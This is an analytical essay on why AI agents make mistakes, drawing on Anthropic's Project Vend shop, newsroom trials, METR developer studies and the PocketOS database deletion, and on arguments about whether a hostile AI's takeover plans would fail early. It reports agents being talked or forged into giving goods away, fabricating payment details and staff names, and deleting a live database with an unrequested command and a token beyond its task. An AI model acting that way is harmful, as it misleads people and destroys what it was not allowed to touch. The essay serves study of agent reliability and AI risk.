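# Why AI agents blunder: missing knowledge, trained helpfulness, lost memory or weak reasoning

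## AI agents and the argument built on their mistakes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal over many steps. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and order stock. Some agents have sold goods below cost, deleted databases and believed implausible stories. Some people infer from these blunders that a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) would fail at its first hostile plans, and that people would see it fail. They reason that it would lack facts about the world, just as a capable AI running a shop fails because it lacks facts about the shop. Whether this follows depends on why agents blunder, and there are at least four possible causes.

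### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or change a price by itself. To do that, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that consists of its prompts, tools, notes and procedures. The scaffold gives the model a text containing the agent's instructions, its goal, descriptions of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output may be a message to a person or a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, changing a price or running a command, in a format the scaffold can recognise. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and passes the longer text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, the budget runs out or somebody stops it.

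What the model learned in training usually stays fixed while the agent works, and only the text carries over from one turn of the loop to the next. So everything the agent has found out about this particular job has to be in that text or somewhere the agent can look it up.

The text can't grow forever, because each model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, and a job that lasts for weeks outgrows it. One remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older text with a shorter summary, usually written by the model itself. Another is to let the agent keep notes outside the window. In the *Project Vend* trial, the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small office shop and gave it note-taking tools because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the window. Both remedies can lose information. A summary is written before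 it is clear which details will matter later, so it may leave out important ones, and a note helps only if the agent writes it and later reads it.

How the model behaves in all this depends heavily on a later stage of its training, called helpfulness training. After the first stage, a model merely continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people several responses to the same request and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its responses get higher predicted scores. The weakness of this method is that the score tracks whether a person liked a response, which is close to whether the response was right but not the same. Someone with a mistaken view may prefer the response that agrees with it, and a rater without the time or expertise to check cannot tell a sound correction from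 a bad one. Where agreement scores better than accuracy, even slightly and only on some requests, training strengthens agreement. The model may then become sycophantic, which means it goes along with a person's views or wishes against the evidence or the task. This produces flattery in a chat, and it could lead an agent that controls the prices to give a discount to everyone who asks. Developers know about the problem and train against it, and they also train agents on tasks where a program checks the outcome, so nobody can tell from the method alone how strong the tendency is in a given model.

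### The early-failure argument

The optimistic inference from blunders comes in several versions. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that acts in a situation new to it lacks situational knowledge: facts about the particular place, people, systems and history it is dealing with.
2. Thinking cannot supply these facts, however intelligent the AI is.
3. Plans that an AI makes without these facts fail.
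4. People see the failures and understand what the AI was attempting.
5. So people get warning of a misaligned AI before any such AI succeeds.

The premise about thinking is the oldest part of the argument. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, named the opposite belief in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. The essay argued against the Singularity, the forecast by Ray Kurzweil and others that a smarter-than-human AI would build a still smarter one, and so on, until it had quickly solved every technical problem. Kelly quoted one enthusiast's version, in which the AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories and two days later receives by courier a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. He thought this confused intelligence with work, and wrote that without experiments, prototypes and failures, "an intelligence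 can have thoughts but not results". He argued that nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist until someone runs the experiments, and experiments on living things take months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

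Nine years later, Kelly (2017) reused much of the same passage to argue against the fear of an AI takeover. He also said more about simulation, the obvious objection to his argument. He argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it models only because it leaves something out, and that somebody then has to check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. A reader of Kelly's republished *Thinkism* objected that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on detailed digital models, and that for an AI, experimenting on a model is a kind of thinking. The reader granted that this would not cover everything. Kelly does expect AI to speed up science, and he concedes that he could be wrong about superhuman AI altogether.

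Kelly's essays support the early-failure argument less than its users may suppose. He concludes that discoveries will not arrive overnight, but he does not claim that an AI would fail in public or that anyone would take a warning from it. His examples are also all facts that nobody has yet, whereas a shopkeeping agent mostly lacks facts that people nearby already know, which it can get by asking.

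Later writers applied the same point to hostile plans. In *Contra EY*, Nikita Sokolsky answered a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that closely resembles the one Kelly had mocked. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, gets somebody to mix the resulting proteins and so obtains a tiny factory for lethal machines. Sokolsky objected that the AI is supposed to get all this right without trial and error. Moderna needed 45 days to go from the sequence of the COVID virus to a first batch of vaccine, but 36 years had passed between the first synthesis of such vaccines and their mass manufacture. Sokolsky argued that an AI inventing something wholly new would face the longer kind of delay, and would depend on human hands until it had robots to replace them. He estimated that it would need at least 30 years to do without human supply chains.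 If its plan failed before then, he argued, people would turn against every machine able to run the AI.

Sokolsky extrapolates his figure from how fast people have worked, but he admits that an AI would think far better than they do. An AI that needed people's help would also not necessarily alarm them, since years of laboratory work on its behalf could look to them like ordinary research.

The most explicit argument that AI failures would provide early warning comes from *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), which is named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. An AI planning a takeover has to estimate how much preparation it needs. Many of the quantities involved cannot be known without large experiments, which people might notice, so the AI must either act on poor information or risk exposure. titotal then imagines a thousand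 hostile AIs in hiding. Each needs ten years to prepare, but their estimates scatter around ten years with a standard deviation of two, and the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. In repeated simulations, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, long before the attacker was ready. With only ten AIs it most often came at about 7.5 years, and with three there was a decent chance that the first attacker had prepared for long enough.

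titotal offers these numbers as an illustration and not as a forecast. They depend on each AI making its own separate error. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, would tend to err in the same direction, and a thousand of them might behave more like three.

The simulation also shows that the argument has two versions of different strength. In Kelly's version, missing data would stop even a perfect reasoner. In titotal's version, any kind of incompetence is enough, and the evidence includes a chatbot contradicting itself over the energy of a falling elephant, a failure to reason about physics it had surely met in training. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly predicts partial failures from systems that are strong in some areas and weak in others, since such a system may overrate itself or misunderstand a key constraint. Warnings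 caused by incompetence would stop once the systems became competent, whereas a better model would still need to collect any missing data.

A related argument concerns the *Treacherous Turn*, the hypothesis that an AI would act friendly only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. According to LessWrong's page on the hypothesis, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that faking human values is harder than having them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. His argument is about deception rather than missing facts, so shop accounts have little bearing on it.

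Critics have disputed most of the argument's other steps. They reply that an AI may recognize its own gaps and wait, and that few AIs would be both alarming to people and weak enough to fail. They also say that people have so far met the warning signs with "a collective shrug", as *Will there be warning shots?* on the website If Anyone Builds It puts it.

### Five ways of not knowing

Agents' blunders serve as evidence for the argument's first three premises. Developers put a capable model into a situation new to it, and its plans went wrong despite its intelligence. But a blunder supports those premises only if it was caused by missing facts that the model could not have worked out by thinking. Anthropic, for example, speculated that its AI shopkeeper gave in to requests for discounts because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. If so, it might have given the discounts even if it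 had known everything about the shop.

Lists of errors do not settle why AI agents blunder, because the same error can have different causes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers on agent failures and sorts the errors into six clusters, largely by the stage of the agent's work at which they appear. The clusters include wrong use of tools, poor planning, and decline over long tasks as text accumulates. This kind of sorting can show that an agent went wrong when it passed a number to a tool. But the agent might never have been told the right number, might have been told it and lost it, or might have miscalculated.

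Even "the agent did not know" covers several different things. Take an agent that handles orders for a garden centre. On Monday it promises a customer forty rose bushes for Saturday, and on Saturday there are none. Any of the following could lie behind the broken promise:

- The fact could not be had. A freak hailstorm on Thursday destroyed the plants, and on Monday no file, person or forecast could have told the agent so.
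- The agent could have had the fact by looking or asking. The stock list showed twelve bushes, and the agent never opened it.
- The agent knew the fact and did not use it. The customer wanted bare-root roses in July. Asked directly, the model would have explained that growers sell these only in the dormant months, but it took the order anyway.
- The agent saw the fact and then lost it. The manager had written the week before that the rose delivery was off, and compaction dropped the line.
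- The missing thing was a practical skill. The grower had promised forty bushes, in the tone he uses when he means twenty-five at best and perhaps none. A buyer with ten seasons behind her would have heard it.

Only the hailstorm and the grower clearly support the claim that thinking cannot substitute for experience. The July order is close to a counterexample, since the agent had the fact and only needed to think. The remedy for the dropped line is better notes or a larger context window. The unopened stock list is harder to classify. Reading a list is a form of contact with the world, so strictly speaking, thinking alone would not have supplied the fact. But a more intelligent agent would have thought to look, and looking takes little effort. An AI that can fill its gaps by reading files does not have to fail in front of people first.

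The two supporting cases have their limits as well. A storm that nobody can foresee also disrupts human plans, and an agent that cannot know the future can still make its promise conditional. On skill, a commenter under titotal's earlier post *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* argued that an AI put into a robot would not manage a backflip on its first attempt, however many manuals it had read. Another commenter agreed, but replied that the AI would know it could not do backflips and would either avoid plans that required one or get somebody to train it without revealing why. The first commenter answered that a conspiracy against humanity is bound to include steps for which no training data exist, so the AI would have to risk failing at them.

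Explanations for real blunders divide in a similar way. On the missing-knowledge account, the agent lacks facts about its surroundings, or skills that come with practice, and better reasoning would not have made up for them. On the trained-helpfulness account, the agent has a stable tendency to agree to requests and believe what people tell it, which overrides what it knows. On the memory account, the agent had what it needed but lost it when its text outgrew the context window or a summary left something out. On the weak-reasoning account, the agent had the facts in front of it but failed to draw the consequences, and early slips spoiled later steps. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failures compound faster than in proportion to the length of the task. One blunder can have more than one of these causes. An agent that agrees on Tuesday to stop giving discounts and gives one on Friday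 may have lost Tuesday's conversation, or may still have it in view and give way anyway.

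## Project Vend: the shopkeeper's mistakes and what reduced them

The four explanations could each explain mistakes made in Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic set up in San Francisco in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. Anthropic published an account of the agent's mistakes, then changed the agent and its tools and reported which mistakes became rarer. This provides better evidence about the causes than a list of mistakes would, but weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

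### The first shop

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic told it that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published does not mention discounts, profit margins or who the customers were.

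Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also write emails to wholesalers, but these went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling it. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

The shop lost money, but the agent did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody wanted, and it set up a pre-order service at a customer's suggestion. It was also able to refuse customers, turning down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

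One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stocking decisions. Trained helpfulness doesn't easily explain this mistake, because accepting the offer would have pleased the customer and earned the shop about $85. Claudius may not have known what the drink cost, but it could have found out with a web search.

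Another employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Colleagues wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, though it had the tools to find out. It bought a large batch and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The sales cut that value by 17 percent on a single day in April, Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, an article for The New Yorker.

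For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines and six models, gives more than one reason for such false statements. Sometimes the correct information no longer fits in the context window, or the agent fails to check its claim with a tool. In other cases the agent invents something to satisfy a customer. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, told someone that a pricing team reviewed its prices, and the person asked for the team members' names. The agent noted in its logged reasoning that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones, but it then gave four. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain that answer, because the agent knew it lacked the names.

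Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It kept the price after a customer pointed this out, so by then it was neither missing that fact nor giving way to the customer. Neither Anthropic nor Lewis-Kraus reports how many cans it sold. We would need that number to judge whether the price was a mistake.

Claudius's best-known failure was giving too many discounts. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, which other customers then used to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When one employee asked whether a 25 percent staff discount made sense if 99 percent of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

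Lost memory and trained helpfulness can both contribute to failures like this. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had earlier promised a discount. An agent without a reliable record of its promises cannot easily refute such a claim, but it can ask for proof, and an agent that doesn't ask is being credulous.

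One episode fits none of the explanations well. On March 31, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode.

### The second shop

Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gradually rebuilt the shop. They replaced the older model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had special training in shopkeeping. They gave Claudius a customer relationship management system, a running record of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its inventory now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. It could also compare suppliers in a web browser, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times with its research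 tools before answering a request for a new product.

Two more agents joined Claudius. Clothius designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods. Seymour Cash, an AI manager titled chief executive, set sales targets and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers. The business also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic found Claudius much better at ordinary sales after this, but employees could still trick it. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash looked up wholesalers and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the actual January price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans futures trading in onions. Seymour Cash then cancelled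 the plan.

The model probably knew about the ban but didn't use that knowledge when it acted. The ban is a well-known oddity, and Crossing Wall Street's *Investor Quiz* uses it as a trivia question for people who follow the stock market, so a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen it. Anthropic does not report asking the model about the ban, though this would be easy to test. A researcher could ask the same model, in a fresh conversation, which commodity Americans may not trade futures in, then separately show it the contract and ask whether anything is wrong. If the model answers the question but sees no problem with the contract, it knows about the ban but fails to apply it. If it passes both tests, something about the shop kept it from using what it knew, perhaps the long record or the friendly customer. The quick cancellation doesn't show whether the agents already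 knew the law, because agents that believe whatever the staff tell them would also have cancelled over an invented Turnip Futures Act.

It also isn't certain that the contract was illegal. The U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) applies the ban to onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which may not cover a private deal in an office. Legal or not, the contract was a bad idea, and recognizing that didn't require knowing the statute. It committed a snack shop to a bet on onion prices, at a price taken from the middle of its own estimate, with no fee for carrying the risk.

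Claudius made several errors when an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. It asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius may never have been given a rule about hiring, so that error could be due to missing knowledge. It could have looked up the minimum wage, which is public information. The plan to message the thieves was bad reasoning, because Claudius needed no further facts to see that it couldn't message people nobody had identified.

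The false election began as a vote on a name for the AI manager. An employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius could not see how people had voted, but it believed the claim when it could have asked them. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Claudius was credulous to believe the block vote, and it made a reasoning error when it confused naming a manager with choosing one.

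Missing information played a clearer part in a fraud that Andon Labs describes. Its software showed the agent only the names of Slack users. Somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got the agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a human still had to complete purchases. The agent could not have worked out who was writing by reasoning alone, though the price should have made it suspicious.

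### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try both versions of the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, recounts the shop's three weeks in the paper's newsroom. The first version used Sonnet 3.7, and a person had to approve its purchases. The second used Sonnet 4.5, worked under Seymour Cash and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. The starting balance was $1,000.

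The first version of Claudius was strict when it had only a handful of users, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced two hours of free goods. When a colleague cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, all of which went to staff for free, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

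The second version refused price cuts for a while. Long then produced a forged company document and forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like fraud. Seymour Cash replied that they should accept nothing until one of four named colleagues had confirmed the meeting. But after further discussion with Claudius, it accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

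This mistake fits the missing-knowledge account worst, because the agents had spotted the forgery and named the right check but gave in anyway. Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and limits. Steady pressure on an agent that is disposed to agree could produce much the same behaviour. The two causes are hard to tell apart here, because a long campaign of persuasion both applies pressure and fills the window. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers to its users, so the trial may overstate how easily those models would give in.

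### Which explanations fit which mistakes

The table lists the mistakes with the explanations that fit them and an observation that could tell those explanations apart.

| Mistake | Explanations that fit | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Passing up $100 for a $15 drink | Missing knowledge, if Claudius had no idea of the cost. Weak reasoning, if it knew the cost and missed the profit. Memory, if it meant to return to the offer and lost it. | Whether it ever looked up the drink, and whether the same model takes the offer with both prices in front of it |
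| Selling metal cubes below cost | All four | Whether the losses stop when the cost appears beside every quote, with the same model and the same customers |
| Inventing a payment account | Memory, if it once had the right details. Missing knowledge together with trained helpfulness, if it never had them and made some up to have an answer. | Whether the right details had ever been in its text, and whether they were still there when it gave the false ones |
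| Selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a free fridge | Missing knowledge, but only until the customer spoke up. After that, weak reasoning or memory. | Whether the model sees the problem in a fresh conversation, and how many cans the shop sold |
| Ending discounts and resuming them within days | Memory or trained helpfulness | Whether the decision was still in the context window when Claudius gave the next discount |
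| Agreeing to the onion contract | Missing knowledge, weak reasoning or trained helpfulness | Whether the model can state the law when asked, and whether it objects to the same contract outside the shop |
| Offering a security job at $10 an hour | Missing knowledge about its authority to hire. Weak reasoning for the rest. | Whether it had instructions about hiring, and whether the model can state the minimum wage |
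| Declaring Mihir chief executive | Trained helpfulness, for believing the block vote. Weak reasoning, for confusing the name with the job. | Whether it still makes Mihir chief executive when it has a true count of the votes for the name |
| Accepting the forged board papers | Memory or trained helpfulness | Whether the agents accept the same papers at the start of a fresh conversation, with no pressure before it |

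Most of these checks need only the shop's logs or a few questions to the model. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports making them.

### What reduced the mistakes

Sales improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October.

Anthropic counts the forced checks among the most effective changes. They tended to make prices higher and delivery estimates longer, and both more realistic. This suggests that many of the low quotes came from not checking, since Claudius could search the web from the start. But trained helpfulness would also explain the improvement, because a forced check gives an over-agreeable agent a reason to quote the higher price.

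The inventory display removed one possible cause of selling at a loss, which was not knowing what an item cost, but some loss-making sales continued. Hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50 percent, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic is not sure why they were so cheap. Clothius handled the hats, and Anthropic does not say whether Clothius could see the costs as Claudius could. Some of the tungsten cubes did become profitable, which Anthropic attributes partly to Andon Labs buying a laser engraver to do the lettering itself.

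After Seymour Cash, the AI manager, arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, such as refunds for goods that never came, but Anthropic does not break them down. It concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, and notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer prompts stopped this.

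These results don't show which change reduced the mistakes. The model, the prompts, the tools, the range of goods and the number of shops all changed within the same few months, Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases, and no second shop kept the old arrangements for comparison. Anthropic credits better prompts with reducing the unwise discounts, but adds that its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for them, which would have led even an unchanged Claudius to give fewer. To isolate a cause, somebody would have to make one change, hold the rest fixed and run the same requests again. That is hard to do in a working shop and easier in the simulated vending businesses that Andon Labs also runs.

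The newsroom is somewhat closer to a fair comparison, because the same journalists dealt with both versions within three weeks and had not lost interest. Both versions eventually gave everything away. This makes it more likely that boredom explains part of the improvement at Anthropic, although the journalists had also had a week's practice before the second version arrived.

Andon Labs describes a case in which a much smaller change, a single question, led an agent to reverse its mistake. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, declared a "happy hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold another customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. Then somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable. The agent calculated that it had taken on costs of about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs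 for guidance and ended up cancelling orders. Andon Labs says that reminders to consider profit often counteract exploitative requests. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the agent had the knowledge it needed and wasn't using it. It doesn't show whether the cause was trained helpfulness or weak reasoning, and Andon Labs sees both in the happy hour.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Anthropic attributes the mistakes to poor scaffolding and training to be helpful, though it is certain of neither. After the first phase, it wrote that many of the mistakes were "very likely the result of the model needing additional scaffolding", meaning more careful prompts and better business tools. It only "speculated" about the role of helpfulness training. After the second phase, it still thought a lack of scaffolding was the likely reason for the early struggles. It now also suspected that many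 of the problems came from training to be helpful, which led the models to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

The two diagnoses are compatible. The first account gives Claude's readiness to grant requests as an example of a problem that better scaffolding could correct, through stronger prompts and regular reflection on how the business was doing. But scaffolding can address any of the four causes. A cost display supplies a missing fact, customer records make up for lost memory, and a compulsory check can make up for poor reasoning or hold back an agent that is too eager to agree. So even if Anthropic is right that scaffolding would fix most of the mistakes, that doesn't show what caused them.

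Andon Labs is blunter about helpfulness, calling all its agents "very sycophantic" and reporting that they gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Missing knowledge can't easily explain this, and neither can lost memory if the instruction was still in the agent's context. But neither company compared its agents with a model that had not gone through helpfulness training, so the evidence supports little more than a suspicion that this training was the cause.

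Eagerness to please also doesn't explain some mistakes, such as the Irn-Bru offer. In a newer example, Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge of a full-sized San Francisco shop in 2026, with up to $100,000 to spend. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent hired two employees and then forgot to schedule either of them for opening day, though it got one to come in at the last minute. The agent had no customer to please, and it had hired the employees itself.

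## The case for missing knowledge

Language models have read far more than any shopkeeper or programmer, but their blunders may still come from a lack of knowledge. The case for this rests on a distinction that the economist Friedrich Hayek drew in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that general rules of the kind science discovers are only part of what people know. Much of the rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which almost everyone has about their own work and outsiders lack.

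Hayek was arguing against central planning. A planning board works from statistics, and whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location, quality or other details, even if a decision depends on those details. He concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the final decisions.

An agent on its first day at a company is in much the same position as Hayek's planning board. It knows a great deal about shops or databases in general, but not that one supplier always delivers late in December or that half the office works from home on Fridays. Often nobody has written such things down, so training on more text would not supply them. Greater intelligence would not help the board either, because the knowledge never reaches it. But an agent, unlike the board, can work in one place for months and gradually acquire this local knowledge, if it keeps what it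 learns.

### Learning by doing

Narayanan applies a similar idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that draws on his 2025 paper with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. He argues that the period of learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing, with self-driving cars as his example. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this would slow AI down. An agent that books travel will meet unusual cases that its developers did not foresee. Narayanan thinks agents can learn to handle these, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. The data then arrive only as fast as the work gets done, and people may not want an unfinished system to practise on them.

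He adds that agents do better where errors do little harm. He finds a tool that writes research reports more useful than one that shops on the web, because a bad paragraph does less damage than a bad purchase. He also doubts that "running a successful company" is a skill an AI could simply have, since success depends on an advantage over competitors who may be using the same AI. Local knowledge, in Hayek's sense, is one source of such an advantage.

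Narayanan says it would count against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became good enough to replace practice in the world. He does not infer that a hostile AI's plans would fail. He told Cotra that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. He expects early warning signs but thinks people may miss them if they do too little of the right kinds of measurement.

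Two later statements of the view put less weight on knowledge. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. These limits can include permissions and laws, which an agent may run into without lacking any knowledge. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a newer paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its authors, which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for unreliability, because an agent that does a job correctly on Monday and gets it wrong on Tuesday with the same information had the facts it needed.

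### METR's trial with experienced developers

Software projects are a good place to look for the effects of local knowledge, because their maintainers know a lot that is not in the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and typically had more than a million lines of code.

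Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For nearly all of these, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The jobs took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

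To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence that five contributed. One was the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code base. A developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and picked the wrong places to make edits. Another described a line of code that had to stay because an unusual case required it for compatibility with older versions. The developers knew what data the program would handle in use, but the model did not, and this was "very hard" to explain to it. The other four factors were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, and the AI's unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions.

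The evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from developers' own reports. Becker and colleagues do not attribute any particular share of the 19 percent slowdown to it, and they call their whole analysis of the factors speculative. They did find that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Missing knowledge would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that a helper saves little time for someone who could do the job from memory.

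One report from the trial suggests otherwise. A developer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and Cursor found a helper function in the code that the developer had not known about. An agent can find at least some local facts in the code, including a few that the project's own developers have missed.

The 19 percent figure is also out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, and that interval also included zero.

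METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the work AI helps with most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

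If that is right, it weakens the claim that unwritten knowledge is a fixed barrier. Maintainers probably did not write down everything they knew between the two trials, so it is more likely that the tools got better at working out a project's habits from its code, or improved so much in other ways that the missing knowledge mattered less. Neither trial tested which of these explanations is correct.

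### The PocketOS deletion

A false belief about one company's systems seems to have been the decisive cause of a database deletion in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident on X on April 25 and said it had happened the previous afternoon.

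The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that Crane had created this token to manage web domains and did not know it also permitted deletions.

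The agent then deleted the volume with a single command, which Railway's system carried out without a confirmation step. The volume also held the live customer database, and Railway kept the backups in the same place, so both were deleted within nine seconds. Crane's staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records and calendars, though he later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This fits the missing-knowledge account well. Whether the staging and live systems share storage depends on how the company set them up, so the agent could not have worked it out by reasoning about databases in general.

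But the missing fact, like the unopened stock list at the garden centre, was available, and the agent could probably have found it in a minute. The agent said in its reply that it had neither checked whether other environments used the same volume nor read Railway's documentation. The documentation did contain the fact about the backups, although Crane complained that it was buried there. The agent could also have asked Crane. He did not know what the token permitted, but he could have told the agent not to delete the volume.

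The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the mistake, since a model asked to explain a disaster will readily produce a plausible account. The agent also cited a rule against unrequested destructive commands, but as Financial Express quotes it, the rule covers commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, and the deletion went through Railway. Still, the reply shows that the model could state the relevant principle, to check before destroying something, but had not applied it. That failure to use what it knew was as necessary to the accident as the missing fact. An agent that knew about the shared storage would presumably have left the volume alone, as would one that didn't know but checked first.

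People had also made the mistake possible. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane himself. If the token could only have managed domains, the same false belief would have produced an error message.

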